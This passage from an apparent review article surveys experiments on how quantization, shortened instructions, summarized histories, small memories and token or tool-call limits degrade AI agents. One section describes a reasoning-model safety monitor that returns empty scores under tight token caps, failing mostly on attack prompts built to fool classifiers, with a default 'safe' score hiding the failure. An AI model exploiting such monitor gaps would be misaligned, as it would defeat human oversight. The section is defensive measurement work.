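| All ten failed calls used up | 1.1% | 10.1% |
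| Five or more failed calls | 11.2% | 37.9% |
| Task not solved, or more than two failed calls | about 43% | about 60% |

According to the paper, the generous error allowance hid the damage because the 4-bit agent usually recovered from its extra failed calls before the allowance ran out. The gap in solved tasks is 1.3 points when ten failed calls are allowed, and is projected to grow to 7.5 points with five and 16.7 with two.

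The allowance can't be the whole explanation. The 4-bit agent exhausted it in 41 more episodes than the 16-bit agent, and scored zero in all of them. If this had turned 41 successes into failures, its score would have dropped by nine points, but the net loss was only six episodes out of 456. So many of the extra failed calls probably came in episodes the agent would have lost anyway, as the paper partly acknowledges. Gains on other tasks may also have offset some losses. The 4-bit agent did worse than the 16-bit one on 33 tasks, better on 26 and equally well on 55.

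The other combinations serve as negative controls. If the allowance hides extra errors, reducing it should reveal a gap only where quantization added many errors. For Qwen-3.6-27B, which made almost no out-of-list calls at either precision, the projected gap stays flat across all allowances. The gap widens by more than 0.2 points only for Gemma-4-31B in telecom. This supports the explanation, but only that one combination shows the predicted widening.

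Rerunning the experiment with smaller allowances would give better evidence than a projection, because an agent told it was allowed only two failed calls might check its tool list more carefully.

### Why rounding repeats old mistakes

Gemma-4-31B's out-of-list calls rose from 649 to 1,646 in telecom, but it made almost no new kinds of mistake. Only 3 of the 1,646 calls named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called, and tool frequencies had a correlation of 0.97 between the two precisions.

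The paper explains this with the model's *logits*, the scores that determine which token it writes next. Suppose the correct token has a logit z_c and its strongest competitor has z_w. The margin between them is m = z_c − z_w. Rounding the weights adds an error η, so the new margin is:

m′ = m + η

If m′ falls below zero, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring token writes the wrong one. If the error follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, it reverses 42% of correct choices with a margin of 0.1, 16% with a margin of 0.5, and 2% with a margin of 1. Doubling the standard deviation raises the last two figures to 31% and 16%. Choices with a wide margin become vulnerable only when the rounding error is large, which can explain why 8-bit weights did little harm. This account also explains the repeated mistakes, because the token that replaces the correct one is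 usually one that already scored almost as high.

Quantization errors can also turn a wrong choice into a right one. At a margin of exactly zero, a symmetric error is as likely to help as to hurt, and just below zero it helps on balance. The paper's claim that the harm is greatest for margins near zero is therefore true only for margins slightly above zero. Quantization makes an agent worse only if the agent has more narrow successes than narrow failures, which is likely for a reasonably capable model.

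The other models fit the account only loosely. The Qwen models made few out-of-list calls at either 16 or 4 bits. But Gemma-4-26B-A4B started with nearly the same error rate as Gemma-4-31B, and its number of out-of-list calls grew by only about 5%. A high error rate at full precision is therefore a warning, but it doesn't predict how much compression will hurt a model or which tasks it will affect most. For Gemma-4-31B, the rate of out-of-list calls rose by about 17 to 18 points on average, both for tasks that started with a low rate and for those that started with a high one. If the error rate at full precision indicated how many choices were close, the rate should have risen more on tasks where it started higher.

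The 4-bit agent's error rate was 1.3 to 2 times the 16-bit agent's at every stage of an episode, and both rates fell in the quarter of cases with the longest context. This is evidence against the explanation that quantization makes a model forget its instructions as the conversation grows, because the damage should then get worse late in an episode. It doesn't confirm the margin account, since the logs didn't record the logits.

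### A prompt that repairs bad calls

If quantization mostly makes an agent repeat a small set of known mistakes, blocking those mistakes should undo much of the damage. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* tests this with a program that checks each tool call before it reaches the environment. When a call names an unknown tool or has invalid arguments, the program returns an error message and asks the agent to correct the call, up to three times.

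With this repair prompt, Gemma-4-31B's out-of-list calls at 4 bits fell from 1,646 to 82, and no episode exhausted its allowance. The share of solved tasks rose by 5.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 10.8 points) to 71.3%, compared with 66.7% for the 16-bit agent without the repair prompt. Part of the drop in bad calls is due to how they are counted, because the program intercepts them before the environment can record a failure, in effect letting the agent retry without penalty. But episodes also shortened from 17.9 turns to 15.9, so the prompt probably improved the agent's behavior as well.

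The paper tested the repair prompt on five telecom models at all three precisions, and this was the only significant gain in the 15 tests. The result is consistent with the prompt helping where quantization did damage, but the data can't establish that. The prompt also raised the 16-bit Gemma-4-31B's score by 2.2 points, and the interval for the difference between the two gains runs from −3.2 to 10.7. The 4-bit Gemma-4-26B-A4B's score fell by 4.2 points with the prompt, which could be chance.

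The Gemma and Qwen models used different quantization recipes, which might explain some of the difference between the families. But Gemma was damaged more even though its recipe was finer and should normally have caused less damage. A stronger limitation is that only one combination of model and domain was seriously damaged, on one benchmark, so the results show that a flat score can hide a large rise in errors but not how often this happens.

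### Lost information and lost patience

Evicting 90% of a cache and rounding weights to 4 bits can both cause sudden failure, but the failures need different fixes. In the cache experiments, the model could no longer find the answer, so retrying wouldn't help unless it could reread the source. The quantized agent in the picture-message episode had found the right diagnosis and failed only because it made more mistakes than the environment allowed. A higher limit on mistakes, or a check on its tool calls, could have prevented the failure.

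A tester can detect early that an agent is exhausting its allowance by counting failed calls. But when tokens are erased from the cache, the agent's output may show no sign of it until the last attention head holding a token loses it, so the tester has to log which tokens each head retained.

As the projected allowance falls from ten failed calls to two, the 4-bit agent's failure rate rises fairly gradually, from 35% to about 60%. Hallucination seems to jump more sharply near 90% eviction, although the range of eviction rates over which the jump occurs is unknown.

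An agent could also have both problems at once. If eviction removed part of its tool list, it might start calling tools it doesn't have, and the failed calls would use up its allowance. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* kept the cache at 16 bits in every run, and Ananthanarayanan and colleagues didn't test tools, so neither shows how much worse the combination would be.

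## Experiments that shorten instructions, histories and memories

Cache eviction and quantization change how a model stores text. An operator can also cut the text itself by shortening the agent's instructions, replacing its history with a summary, or keeping fewer notes between sessions. These cuts don't require access to the model's internals, so they are often the only ones available to an operator who rents a model from a provider. Most experiments on these cuts use agents with tools, unlike most cache experiments.

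### How far instructions can shrink

*Control Under Compression* measures success at six budgets for nine sets of instructions, each for a different agent, such as one that schedules meetings across time zones or one that decides when to escalate a refund. Each full set is 1,187 to 1,890 tokens long and covers the tools, the rules and the required format for every action. Each set has 25 test tasks, and three Qwen models attempted every task with each main method at each budget. Including some extra tests of an existing tool, there were 15,525 runs. A program checks the final state of a simulated environment and fails any agent that reached that state through a forbidden action.

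The study compares five ways to shorten instructions:

- *Truncation* keeps the beginning and drops the rest.
- *Rewriting* asks a language model for a shorter version.
- *Section selection* keeps whole passages in their original wording and order, taking some from each kind of section.
- *Rule selection* splits the instructions into separate rules, picks the most important ones along with any rules they depend on, and has a model write them out.
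- *LLMLingua*, the existing tool, deletes individual tokens that a small language model rates as uninformative. Only two of the three Qwen models ran with it.

| Instructions retained | Section selection | Rule selection | Rewriting | Truncation | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92.4% | 80.4% | 92.7% | 55.4% | not tested |
| 50% | 67.9% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 22.1% | 10.0% |
| 35% | 47.0% | 39.0% | 19.9% | 16.6% | not tested |
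| 25% | 20.4% | 21.2% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 2.4% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0% |

Agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs with the full instructions, and in nearly as many when section selection or rewriting cut the instructions to 75% of their length. Between 75% and 50%, the success rate fell by 55 percentage points with rewriting and 24 with section selection. With rewriting, it fell another 18 points by 35% and only 3 more by 25%, while with section selection it fell another 21 and then 27. At 10%, the two methods were within two points of each other. The study tested no lengths between 75% and 50%, so it can't show whether rewriting fails gradually over that range or all at once at some point in it.

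When the two best methods made the safe cut, retaining 75%, they reduced the estimated cost of a run by 17 to 19%, but the runs took slightly longer.

### Why equal lengths gave unequal results

At 35% retention, section selection and rewriting both left about 503 tokens, but one succeeded more than twice as often as the other. At 50%, LLMLingua left 607 tokens, and the other methods except truncation left 665 to 721. That difference is small compared with the gap between success rates of 10.0% and 67.9%.

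The likely reason is that instructions stop working if certain small pieces go missing. An agent can't call a tool whose name is missing a syllable. LLMLingua selects tokens one at a time, and none of its nine shortened versions at 50% kept every name that the agent had to reproduce exactly. At 25%, all 450 of its runs failed because software could not parse the agent's actions. All the tasks use the same action format, so losing one piece of it can make every task fail. Section selection avoids this by keeping passages intact.

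Rewriting caused a different kind of failure. At 35%, its agents mostly still produced readable actions but failed when they used the tools. Such failures are harder to catch automatically than an action that software rejects at once. The study didn't restore missing rules individually to see which failures disappeared, so it does not establish which losses caused them.

### A minimum length for the rules

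Before running an agent with rule selection, an operator can add up the length of all the rules marked as mandatory and any rules they depend on. If the total exceeds the budget, the shortened instructions can't contain everything the agent must know.

The benchmark's reference lists contain 169 rules, and 164 of them are mandatory, so a compressor can drop few of them and has to save space mainly by shortening the wording.

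| Instructions retained | Sets that meet the minimum | Success where they do | Success where they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 of 9 | 80.4% | none |
| 50% | 3 of 9 | 85.3% | 31.6% |
| 35% | 2 of 9 | 52.7% | 35.0% |
| 25% | 1 of 9 | 26.7% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 0 of 9 | none | 2.4% |

Six of the nine sets drop below their minimum between 75% and 50%, which is also where rule selection loses the most success. This fits the idea that a curve is steep where many tasks have similar needs. Fitting the rules in isn't enough to preserve success, though, because the sets that still met their minimum at 35% and 25% did far worse than they did at full length. Failing the check is a good reason to expect trouble, but sets that pass still need to be tested. The check relies on an automatic list of rules, which may be incomplete, and it doesn't measure whether a model will understand the shortened wording.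 The comparison is also weak at small budgets, where it's between one or two instruction sets and all the others.

### A large difference that was not significant

Before the runs, the researchers committed to one comparison, between rule selection and rewriting at 35% and 25% retained. Rule selection did better by 19.1 points at 35% (95% interval −0.6 to 40.6) and by 4.4 points at 25% (−21.2 to 26.1). Neither difference was statistically significant.

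The 19-point difference could be chance, even with 675 runs per method, because the question was whether rule selection would work better on instructions in general, and the experiment covered only nine sets of instructions. The results varied greatly between sets. At 35%, rule selection was 84 points better than rewriting for an agent that triages incidents and 23 points worse for one that delegates access, and three sets had no successes with either method. At 25%, rewriting was 83 points better for the agent that schedules meetings.

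Each combination of set, method and budget also had only one shortened text, which was used in all 75 runs. An 83-point gap might therefore come from one lucky rewrite rather than a real advantage for rewriting that kind of instruction. Testing several rewrites of each set would have helped distinguish these explanations. Until someone does that, the practical lesson is to test the exact shortened text the agent will use, since neither the method's average nor the percentage retained predicts how well that text will work.

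### Shorter histories and unreliable agents

An operator shortens instructions once, but a long-running agent may compact its history several times in one episode. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, using AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps. They ran two models three times on each of 90 tasks, with the full history and with several smaller windows. As the window shrank, the share of tasks an agent solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share it solved at least once.

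Comparing the share of tasks solved in all three runs with the share solved at least once helps to show whether each task fails suddenly at its own window size, which a pooled failure curve can't show. If a smaller window made a tenth of the tasks impossible and left the others perfectly reliable, both shares would fall to 90%. If it instead lowered the chance of success on every task from 100% to 90%, the share solved all three times would fall to 73%, while the share solved at least once would fall only to 99.9%. The AppWorld results look more like the second case, so many individual tasks seem to degrade gradually.

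An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), supports this for one model but complicates it for another. The study ran each of 168 AppWorld tasks twice. The compacting agents had a window of 4,096 tokens and summarized their histories with a prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system.

| Model and history | Solved in both runs | Solved in one | Solved in neither |
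|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, full | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax-M3, summarized | 59.5% | 23.8% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, full | 73.8% | 17.9% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, summarized | 33.3% | 25.6% | 41.1% |

With summaries, the share of tasks that MiniMax-M3 solved in both runs fell by 18 points, and 7 of those points were tasks it now solved only once. Kimi-K2.7-Code's share fell by 40 points, and most of that drop came from tasks it now failed both times. Two runs can't show that a task is impossible for an agent, since one with a 30% chance of success fails twice about half the time. Still, "consistency suffers first" describes mild compression better than severe compression.

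The type of compaction also affects how performance falls as the context window shrinks. On 147 other AppWorld tasks, with windows of about 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, MiniMax-M3 did as well with plain truncation, which keeps only the most recent history, as with summaries. At 2,000 tokens it solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation. Truncation works better in AppWorld than it might elsewhere because the apps keep their data, so an agent can usually look up what it has lost. Neither method was consistently better, however. On the 168 test tasks, with a window of 4,096 tokens, MiniMax-M3 did better with summaries (71.4% against 63.7%) and Kimi-K2.7-Code did better with truncation (58.3% against 46.1%).

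Summaries may do harm even when they keep the facts, because the agent loses track of its progress. Min and colleagues took the point just before the end of each recorded run and sampled the agent's next action many times. The agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, 44.6% with a 2,000-token summary, and 77.2% with the history truncated to the same length. The last few steps, which truncation preserves word for word, are apparently a better guide to whether the task is finished than a description of the agent's progress.

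### Tracing failures to single summaries

If an agent compacts its history five times and then fails, the result doesn't show which summary caused the failure, or whether any did. Min and colleagues used *counterfactual continuations* to measure the effect of each summary. At each compaction, they restored the apps to their state at that moment, then let the agent finish nine times from the old context and nine times from the summary, with no further compaction. The difference in success rate is the loss caused by that summary.

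They prove that these losses add up exactly:

Success without compaction − success with compaction = expected sum of the losses at each compaction

For example, an agent might have a 90% chance of success before its first compaction and 85% after it. If the chance is still 85% just before the second compaction and 50% after it, the two compactions account for the whole 40-point drop, with 5 points lost at the first and 35 at the second.

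Of 197 compactions from 82 AppWorld runs, 151 made the rest of the run longer, usually by a few steps. Only 11 reduced the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Most compactions in failed runs made no difference to the chance of success, and some in successful runs lowered it even though the agent went on to succeed. Many of the small drops could be random variation, since two groups of nine continuations often differ by one or two successes when nothing has changed. Random variation is a much less plausible explanation for the 11 large drops.

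The pattern suggests that small windows are risky partly because they force more compactions, each of which could produce a bad summary. If each compaction has an independent 5.6% chance of doing severe harm (11 in 197), then 16% of runs with three compactions would contain a severely harmful one, as would 44% of runs with ten.

Min and colleagues then used the harmful cases to improve the prompt that writes the summaries, without changing any model's weights. A language model compared each harmful summary with the original context and the continuations, identified what had gone wrong, and revised the relevant parts of the prompt. They generated five revised prompts this way and kept the one that performed best in complete runs. The next table shows the share of held-out tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs.

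| Benchmark | Full history | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 78.6% | 68.5% | 79.8% |
| OfficeBench (office work) | 75.8% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| τ²-bench (retail service) | 72.5% | 55.0% | 62.5% |

On AppWorld, the revised prompt recovered all the performance lost to compaction. Its apparent advantage over the full history is only two tasks out of 168. The revised prompt also helped MiniMax-M3, which was not used to develop it. So part of the loss at a given window size comes from the summary prompt, not the window. However, the method needs an environment that testers can save and restore, so it cannot learn directly from live customers.

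### The cost of looking things up again

An agent that loses a fact can often recover it by making extra calls. Liu (2026) measured how many extra calls this takes in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, using a simulated project of ten tasks, some of which depend on others or on shared resources. The agent had 24 turns and could make several tool calls in each. Compression deleted the oldest turns. The table gives averages over ten projects for one DeepSeek model.

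| Compression | Tasks completed | Lookups | Calls that perform tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 22.2 | 17.3 |
| 1.7 times | 87% | 25.4 | 17.3 |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 33.3 | 16.4 |
| 5 times | 72% | 55.1 | 16.3 |
| 10 times | 66% | 63.2 | 13.9 |

At fivefold compression, the agent made two and a half times as many lookups, but the drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant until tenfold compression. GPT-5.5's lookups roughly tripled at fivefold compression, from 21.0 to 63.9, with no significant change in task completion.

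Completion held up partly because the budget was counted in turns, and the compressed agent raised its tool calls per turn from about 1.7 to 3.3. Liu also checked the logs against a limit on tool calls, set at twice the number that a reference solution needs. All ten runs with the full history stayed within this limit, but none did at fivefold or tenfold compression. The same episodes therefore show a gentle decline under a limit on turns and a total collapse under a limit on calls, although the collapse is only a projection from the logs.

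The completion figures also don't measure R_fail(B), because they count tasks within a project rather than whole episodes. If an episode counts as failed when the agent runs out of turns before finishing all ten tasks, seven of the ten episodes failed even with the full history, and eight or nine failed with compression.

Two further experiments support the view that missing facts cause the extra lookups. When Liu replaced the deleted turns with a list of facts from them, within the same fivefold budget, lookups returned to normal (19.5) and completion was 83%. Restoring only the facts the agent could have looked up, such as which tasks depend on which, cut its total tool calls from 72.9 to 35.8. Restoring facts that no lookup could recover, such as how often a task had failed, barely reduced the calls but raised completion from 66% to 78%.

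Compression caused no extra lookups in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. This is weak evidence that compression is harmless there, because the agent completed only 10% of the tasks even with its full history.

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, ran coding agents nearly 35,000 times, and their results mostly support the wider claim that using fewer tokens can mean doing more work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some methods cut a Qwen model's tokens to about a third but made runs 20 to 80% longer. Eleven of the 12 methods also lowered its success rate, by 5 to 13 points. The same model did much better on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs. With old tool results cleared, it used 57% of the tokens and 79% of the time it needed with the full history, and solved 53.7% of tasks rather than 53.0%. One plausible reason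 is that a coding agent's earlier work remains in the code, which the agent can reread.

Their results don't support a general rule that compression adds calls. Clearing old results after every step led to 10 to 27% more calls, but methods that began only once the context had grown large, first clearing results and then summarizing, kept the number near normal. The effect on success also varied by model, with clearing after every step lowering it by 2 points for the Qwen model and 17 for another model, Devstral.

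Satish and colleagues also varied the budget itself. When they raised the Qwen agent's threshold for summarizing from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, the average number of compactions per run fell from 4.9 to 1.2 and success rose from 50.7% to 62.7%. Removing 70% instead of 30% at each compaction lowered success with truncation from 61.3% to 50.7%, but raised it with summaries from 50.7% to 60.0%, possibly because the agent rewrote its summary less often. Each of these figures comes from 75 runs on 25 tasks, so differences of about ten points are suggestive at best.

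The average can also stay nearly the same while the agent solves different tasks. With one compression method, the agent solved 52 of the 100 bug-fixing tasks, compared with 53 when it had the full history. It solved seven tasks that it had failed with the full history, and failed eight that it had solved. Some of these differences are surely ordinary variation between runs.

### Memories measured in words

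Agents that work for the same person over many sessions also keep notes, and the budget for these can be tiny. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, gave GPT-4o-mini questions about invented people whose circumstances change, such as someone who moves from Boston to Austin. Each question came with about ten stored statements. A program that was told exactly which statements were out of date removed them, then cut the rest to fit a word budget. The results come from 102 questions.

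| Word budget | Words used | Current fact survives | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.7 | 15.7% | 13.7% |
| 20 | 20.3 | 30.4% | 25.5% |
| 30 | 30.2 | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| 40 | 40.2 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 60 | 57.1 | 82.4% | 74.5% |
| 90 | 59.0 | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| 150 | 59.0 | 83.3% | 80.4% |

Accuracy doesn't change between 90 and 150 words because the memories averaged 59 words once the outdated statements were removed, which left nothing to add. Below that length, accuracy is roughly proportional to the budget, so cutting the budget from 60 words to 30 reduces the number of correct answers by slightly more than half. Accuracy declines gradually rather than collapsing because each question needs one fact, and a smaller memory is steadily less likely to contain it.

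A benchmark with larger budgets might show no decline. In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami (2025) ran 300 simulations of agents with five memory budgets and several rules for forgetting. The benchmark, FiFA, combines scores for coherence, completed goals, memory of social facts, privacy and cost. The best rule scored about 0.911. If a score like this stayed flat from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, it wouldn't contradict the slope in the table. Even 2,000 tokens are roughly 1,500 words, or 25 times as many as Vinayaka's memories needed, so the entire range could lie on the plateau.

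A combined score could also stay flat while memory got worse, because a smaller memory costs less and holds fewer private details that could leak. If the five scores counted equally, ten-point gains in both privacy and cost would cancel out a 20-point drop in memory for social facts. Plotting each score separately would show the drop.

### When a bad memory is worse than none

Success rates don't distinguish an agent that admits it lacks a fact from one that invents it. Kwon (2026) designed a test for this in *Reclaim Evaluation*. In one problem, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, but someone has told the model that the pens come to $27, so it gives a total of $55. A new session then receives only a short note about the first session and a correction stating that the pens' subtotal is wrong. The model can work out the right total, $46, if the note contains the prices and quantities,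 but not if it contains only the $55.

With an empty note, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok-4.3 always declined to answer. With a lossy note that kept only the wrong total, they gave a wrong answer in 17% and 57% of trials, respectively. Kwon found the same tendency in four of eight models, while the other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined with either note. The comparison slightly favors the empty note, because a model with no numbers can do little but decline.

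When the models had to put a number in a required field, that caution mostly disappeared. All six models tested repeated the old wrong total from the lossy note, in 49 to 100% of trials. With an empty note, they never gave that number but usually gave another wrong one. Both errors are severe, but the inherited one may be more dangerous because it looks plausible and agrees with the earlier record.

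In Kwon's results, Grok-4.3 also appears to collapse very sharply, correcting itself every time at a memory "integrity" of 0.6 and never at 0.3. But the test is designed to keep the prices and quantities at settings of 0.5 and above and delete them below, so this drop is not evidence of how real summaries fail. The results do show that the prices and quantities are worth keeping, because a note of the same length that included them but left out the total let both models recover in at least 99% of trials.

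A wrong memory is most harmful when the agent has nothing to check it against. This explains the apparent conflict between Kwon's finding that a wrong memory can be worse than none and Vinayaka's finding that deleting facts was the greater danger. In Vinayaka's experiment, removing outdated statements raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points when the program had correct labels for which ones were outdated, but lowered it by about 18 points when roughly half of the labels were wrong. Keeping an old fact did less harm than deleting a current one by mistake, because the model usually had both facts and could choose between them. Kwon's model had only the wrong value. In Liu's project simulation, where the agent could check, false facts in its notes caused more lookups than having no notes at all, but did not significantly change completion.

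Emptying an agent's memory isn't always safe either. Kwon had models play Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid, without a record of their earlier shots. Frontier models repeated an earlier shot 77 to 91% of the time and never declined to shoot. Claude Opus's average fell from 6.75 hits to 0.375. Players are expected to shoot on every turn, so the models wasted shots instead of saying that they lacked the information.

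An agent's error rate can depend on whether it has a safe option. Kwon adapted 12 customer-service cases from τ-bench, gave agents lossy notes about an exchange, and required them to take one action. When they could transfer the customer to a human, four frontier models did so in 85 to 100% of trials, while Llama-3.3-70B made the wrong exchange in 96%. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange in 79% of trials, Grok-4.3 in 92%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which mostly refused to act, in 4%.

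## Experiments that limit tokens, steps and tool calls

An operator can limit how much an agent does as well as how much it remembers. A *hard cap* ends the run once the agent has used its allowance, whether or not it has finished. With a *stated budget*, the agent knows how much it may use. Many systems combine the two. An agent that doesn't know about a cap behaves as it would without one until the cutoff, so the cap affects only the runs that would have gone past it. An agent that knows its budget can plan around it from the start, which may improve or worsen its results.

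The result also depends on what the software does when the agent reaches the limit. It may discard the run, score whatever the agent has produced so far, or make the agent give a final answer.

### When reasoning leaves no room for the answer

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a single hard cap on the combined length of its reasoning and answer. Most of the truncated outputs were wrong.

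Qwen3-8B can also answer with its reasoning mode switched off, which worked far better under a tight cap. With a 512-token cap, it got 93.1% of the problems right without reasoning and 56.9% with it. With a 256-token cap, it got 87.5% right without reasoning and 18.0% with it. The reasoning mode caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 without reasoning. Most of the loss under the tight caps therefore came from the length of the reasoning, since the model could solve these problems in far fewer tokens.

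A larger model can do worse than a smaller one under the same token cap. With a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got 95.5% of the problems right when it answered directly but 18.4% when it reasoned first, because only 0.7% of its reasoning outputs finished within the cap.

Harder problems need higher token caps. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with reasoning was 18.0% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 54.8% with 2,048 and 71.0% with 4,096.

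Training can reduce how much a model writes. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-4B on four sets of math problems. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, it averaged 62.4% accuracy and 6,132 tokens per response. Two versions they trained to reason briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3%, averaging 1,886 and 2,026 tokens, so much of the original reasoning was unnecessary. Given the original model's average length, most of its responses must have run past 2,048 tokens, and a cap at that level would have cut them off.

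The trained versions were also tested under the cap of 8,192 tokens. On the hardest of the four sets they averaged 2,253 and 2,532 tokens, so a hard cap of 2,048 would still have cut off some of their answers.

### A cap on the reasoning alone

Oladri and colleagues found no such collapse on GSM8K or MATH-500. A small DeepSeek model scored 74.0% and 62.5%, respectively, with no separate limit on thinking, and did about as well with 256 thinking tokens.

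The most likely reason for the difference is that this cap covered only the thinking. When the model reached the cap, the software made it stop reasoning and start its answer, which could run until the whole output reached 10,000 tokens. A model limited to 256 thinking tokens could therefore continue the calculation in its answer.

Nie and colleagues have evidence that giving the answer its own budget helps. Their system passes unfinished reasoning to a separate step that writes the answer. On MATH-500, it beat a similar system without this step by 12.2 points when reasoning was capped at 2,048 tokens, and by 2.2 points at 4,096, where the model reached the cap much less often.

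The two groups also used different models, which could explain part of the contrast. The MATH-500 result from Oladri and colleagues is uncertain because the 95% interval for the smallest sufficient budget runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the entire range of caps they tested.

They found no sufficient budget for problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. With the 10,000-token ceiling, 113 of the 200 runs finished, using about 4,100 tokens on average, so even the largest thinking cap, 4,096 tokens, was barely enough for a typical finished run. The other 87 were still going at 10,000 tokens. Difficulty explains only part of this, since a problem's position in the exam, which roughly tracks difficulty, accounted for less than 19% of the variation in whether a run finished.

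A larger budget won't help a model that is stuck in a loop. The test settings may have partly caused the loops, though. The model always picked its most probable next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. Repeating the test with some randomness in token choice would show whether the 43.5% of runs that never finished were caused by the model or the setting.

### Safety scores that never arrive

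Some operators use a reasoning model as a monitor that scores each prompt for harmfulness. If the model's hidden reasoning uses up the token cap, the monitor returns an empty response. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's o3 returned a valid score at different caps. For simple harmless prompts, the share of valid scores rose along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% at a cap of 46 tokens (95% interval 41 to 51). For harmful prompts with extra text designed to fool a classifier, the share reached 50% at 117 tokens (104 to 129). At 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts.

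A cap of 80 tokens would fall between the two midpoints, so the monitor would give valid scores for most harmless prompts but fail on most attacks. A tester who tried only harmless prompts might therefore approve the cap. The attack prompts differed from the harmless ones in content, length and the added text. Leong doesn't separate these differences, so any of them could be why o3 needed more tokens.

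An operator could easily overlook these failures, because the software assigns a default score to an empty response. If that default means "safe", a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

### Extra steps and unused searches

More steps can help an agent that is able to check and improve its work. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents control the 3D program Blender to reproduce scenes from pictures, and scored their work at checkpoints corresponding to limits of 10 to 150 steps. Across that range, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points out of 100, depending on the model and its settings.

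The gains differed greatly between the five tasks. Scores for working out where a camera had stood rose by 51.3 points on average, with a range of 15.7 to 79.2 across configurations. In this task an agent can render the view from its guess, compare it with the picture and adjust. Scores for building furniture from scratch rose by 2.7 to 8.8 points.

These curves are projections from longer runs, and the scores give partial credit, so they can't be read as R_fail(B).

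The amount of work an agent can do in a given number of steps depends on the software that runs it. Zhao and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code program with the same step limits, and it scored 34.6 overall, compared with 39.5 in their own software. The two programs divide reading, editing and rendering into steps differently. They also use different prompts and manage context differently, so the way they divide work into steps may not be the main cause of the gap.

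Raising the limit does not help an agent that stops before reaching it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested web-search agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find. They applied the limit separately to searches and page visits. The table gives averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Calls allowed per tool | Agent sees remaining budget | Searches | Pages opened | Cost | Correct answers |
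|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

The standard agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100. It often stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck. It made more than 50 calls on only 0.8% of the questions, so halving a limit of 100 would hardly affect it.

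A limit of 10 searches cut many runs short, since the agent averaged 7.9. Yet accuracy was only 2.3 points lower than with a limit of 100, probably because the agent would have failed most of the interrupted questions anyway. Almost nine in ten answers were wrong at every limit, so accuracy had little room to collapse. A model that answered most of these questions correctly could have a very different curve.

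With a limit of 10 tool calls, showing the agent its remaining budget after each call raised accuracy to 12.8%, about the same as the standard agent achieved with a limit of 100. At a limit of 100, it raised the accuracy of three models by 1.0 to 2.0 points. These gains are small, and repeated runs at that limit had margins of up to 1.2 points. The display also came with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, which may account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues would need to test the advice without the numbers to measure its effect.

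### Misjudging what is left

Knowing the limit helps only if an agent can judge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in five models across four environments, including software repair and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They first recorded each model's runs without enforcing a budget. Then they showed the model its own run up to each turn and asked it to estimate a range for the resources it would still need or declare the task impossible.

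In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the resources they would still use more often than they overestimated them. Even in the best combination, the estimated range contained the true amount only 50.2% of the time on successful runs. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating.

The models were also late to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth. Some of this optimism may be reasonable, because looking only at failed runs leaves out similar runs that recovered. But Qwen3-235B solved just 7% of its Sokoban puzzles, and its first estimates scored about the same as rating every puzzle solvable would have.

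The estimates were still useful. Ending each run the first time the model called its task impossible would save 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues asked for the estimates separately from the work, so the results don't show how the same models would act under a stated budget. A model that underestimates how much of its budget a task will use would probably start more work than it can finish.

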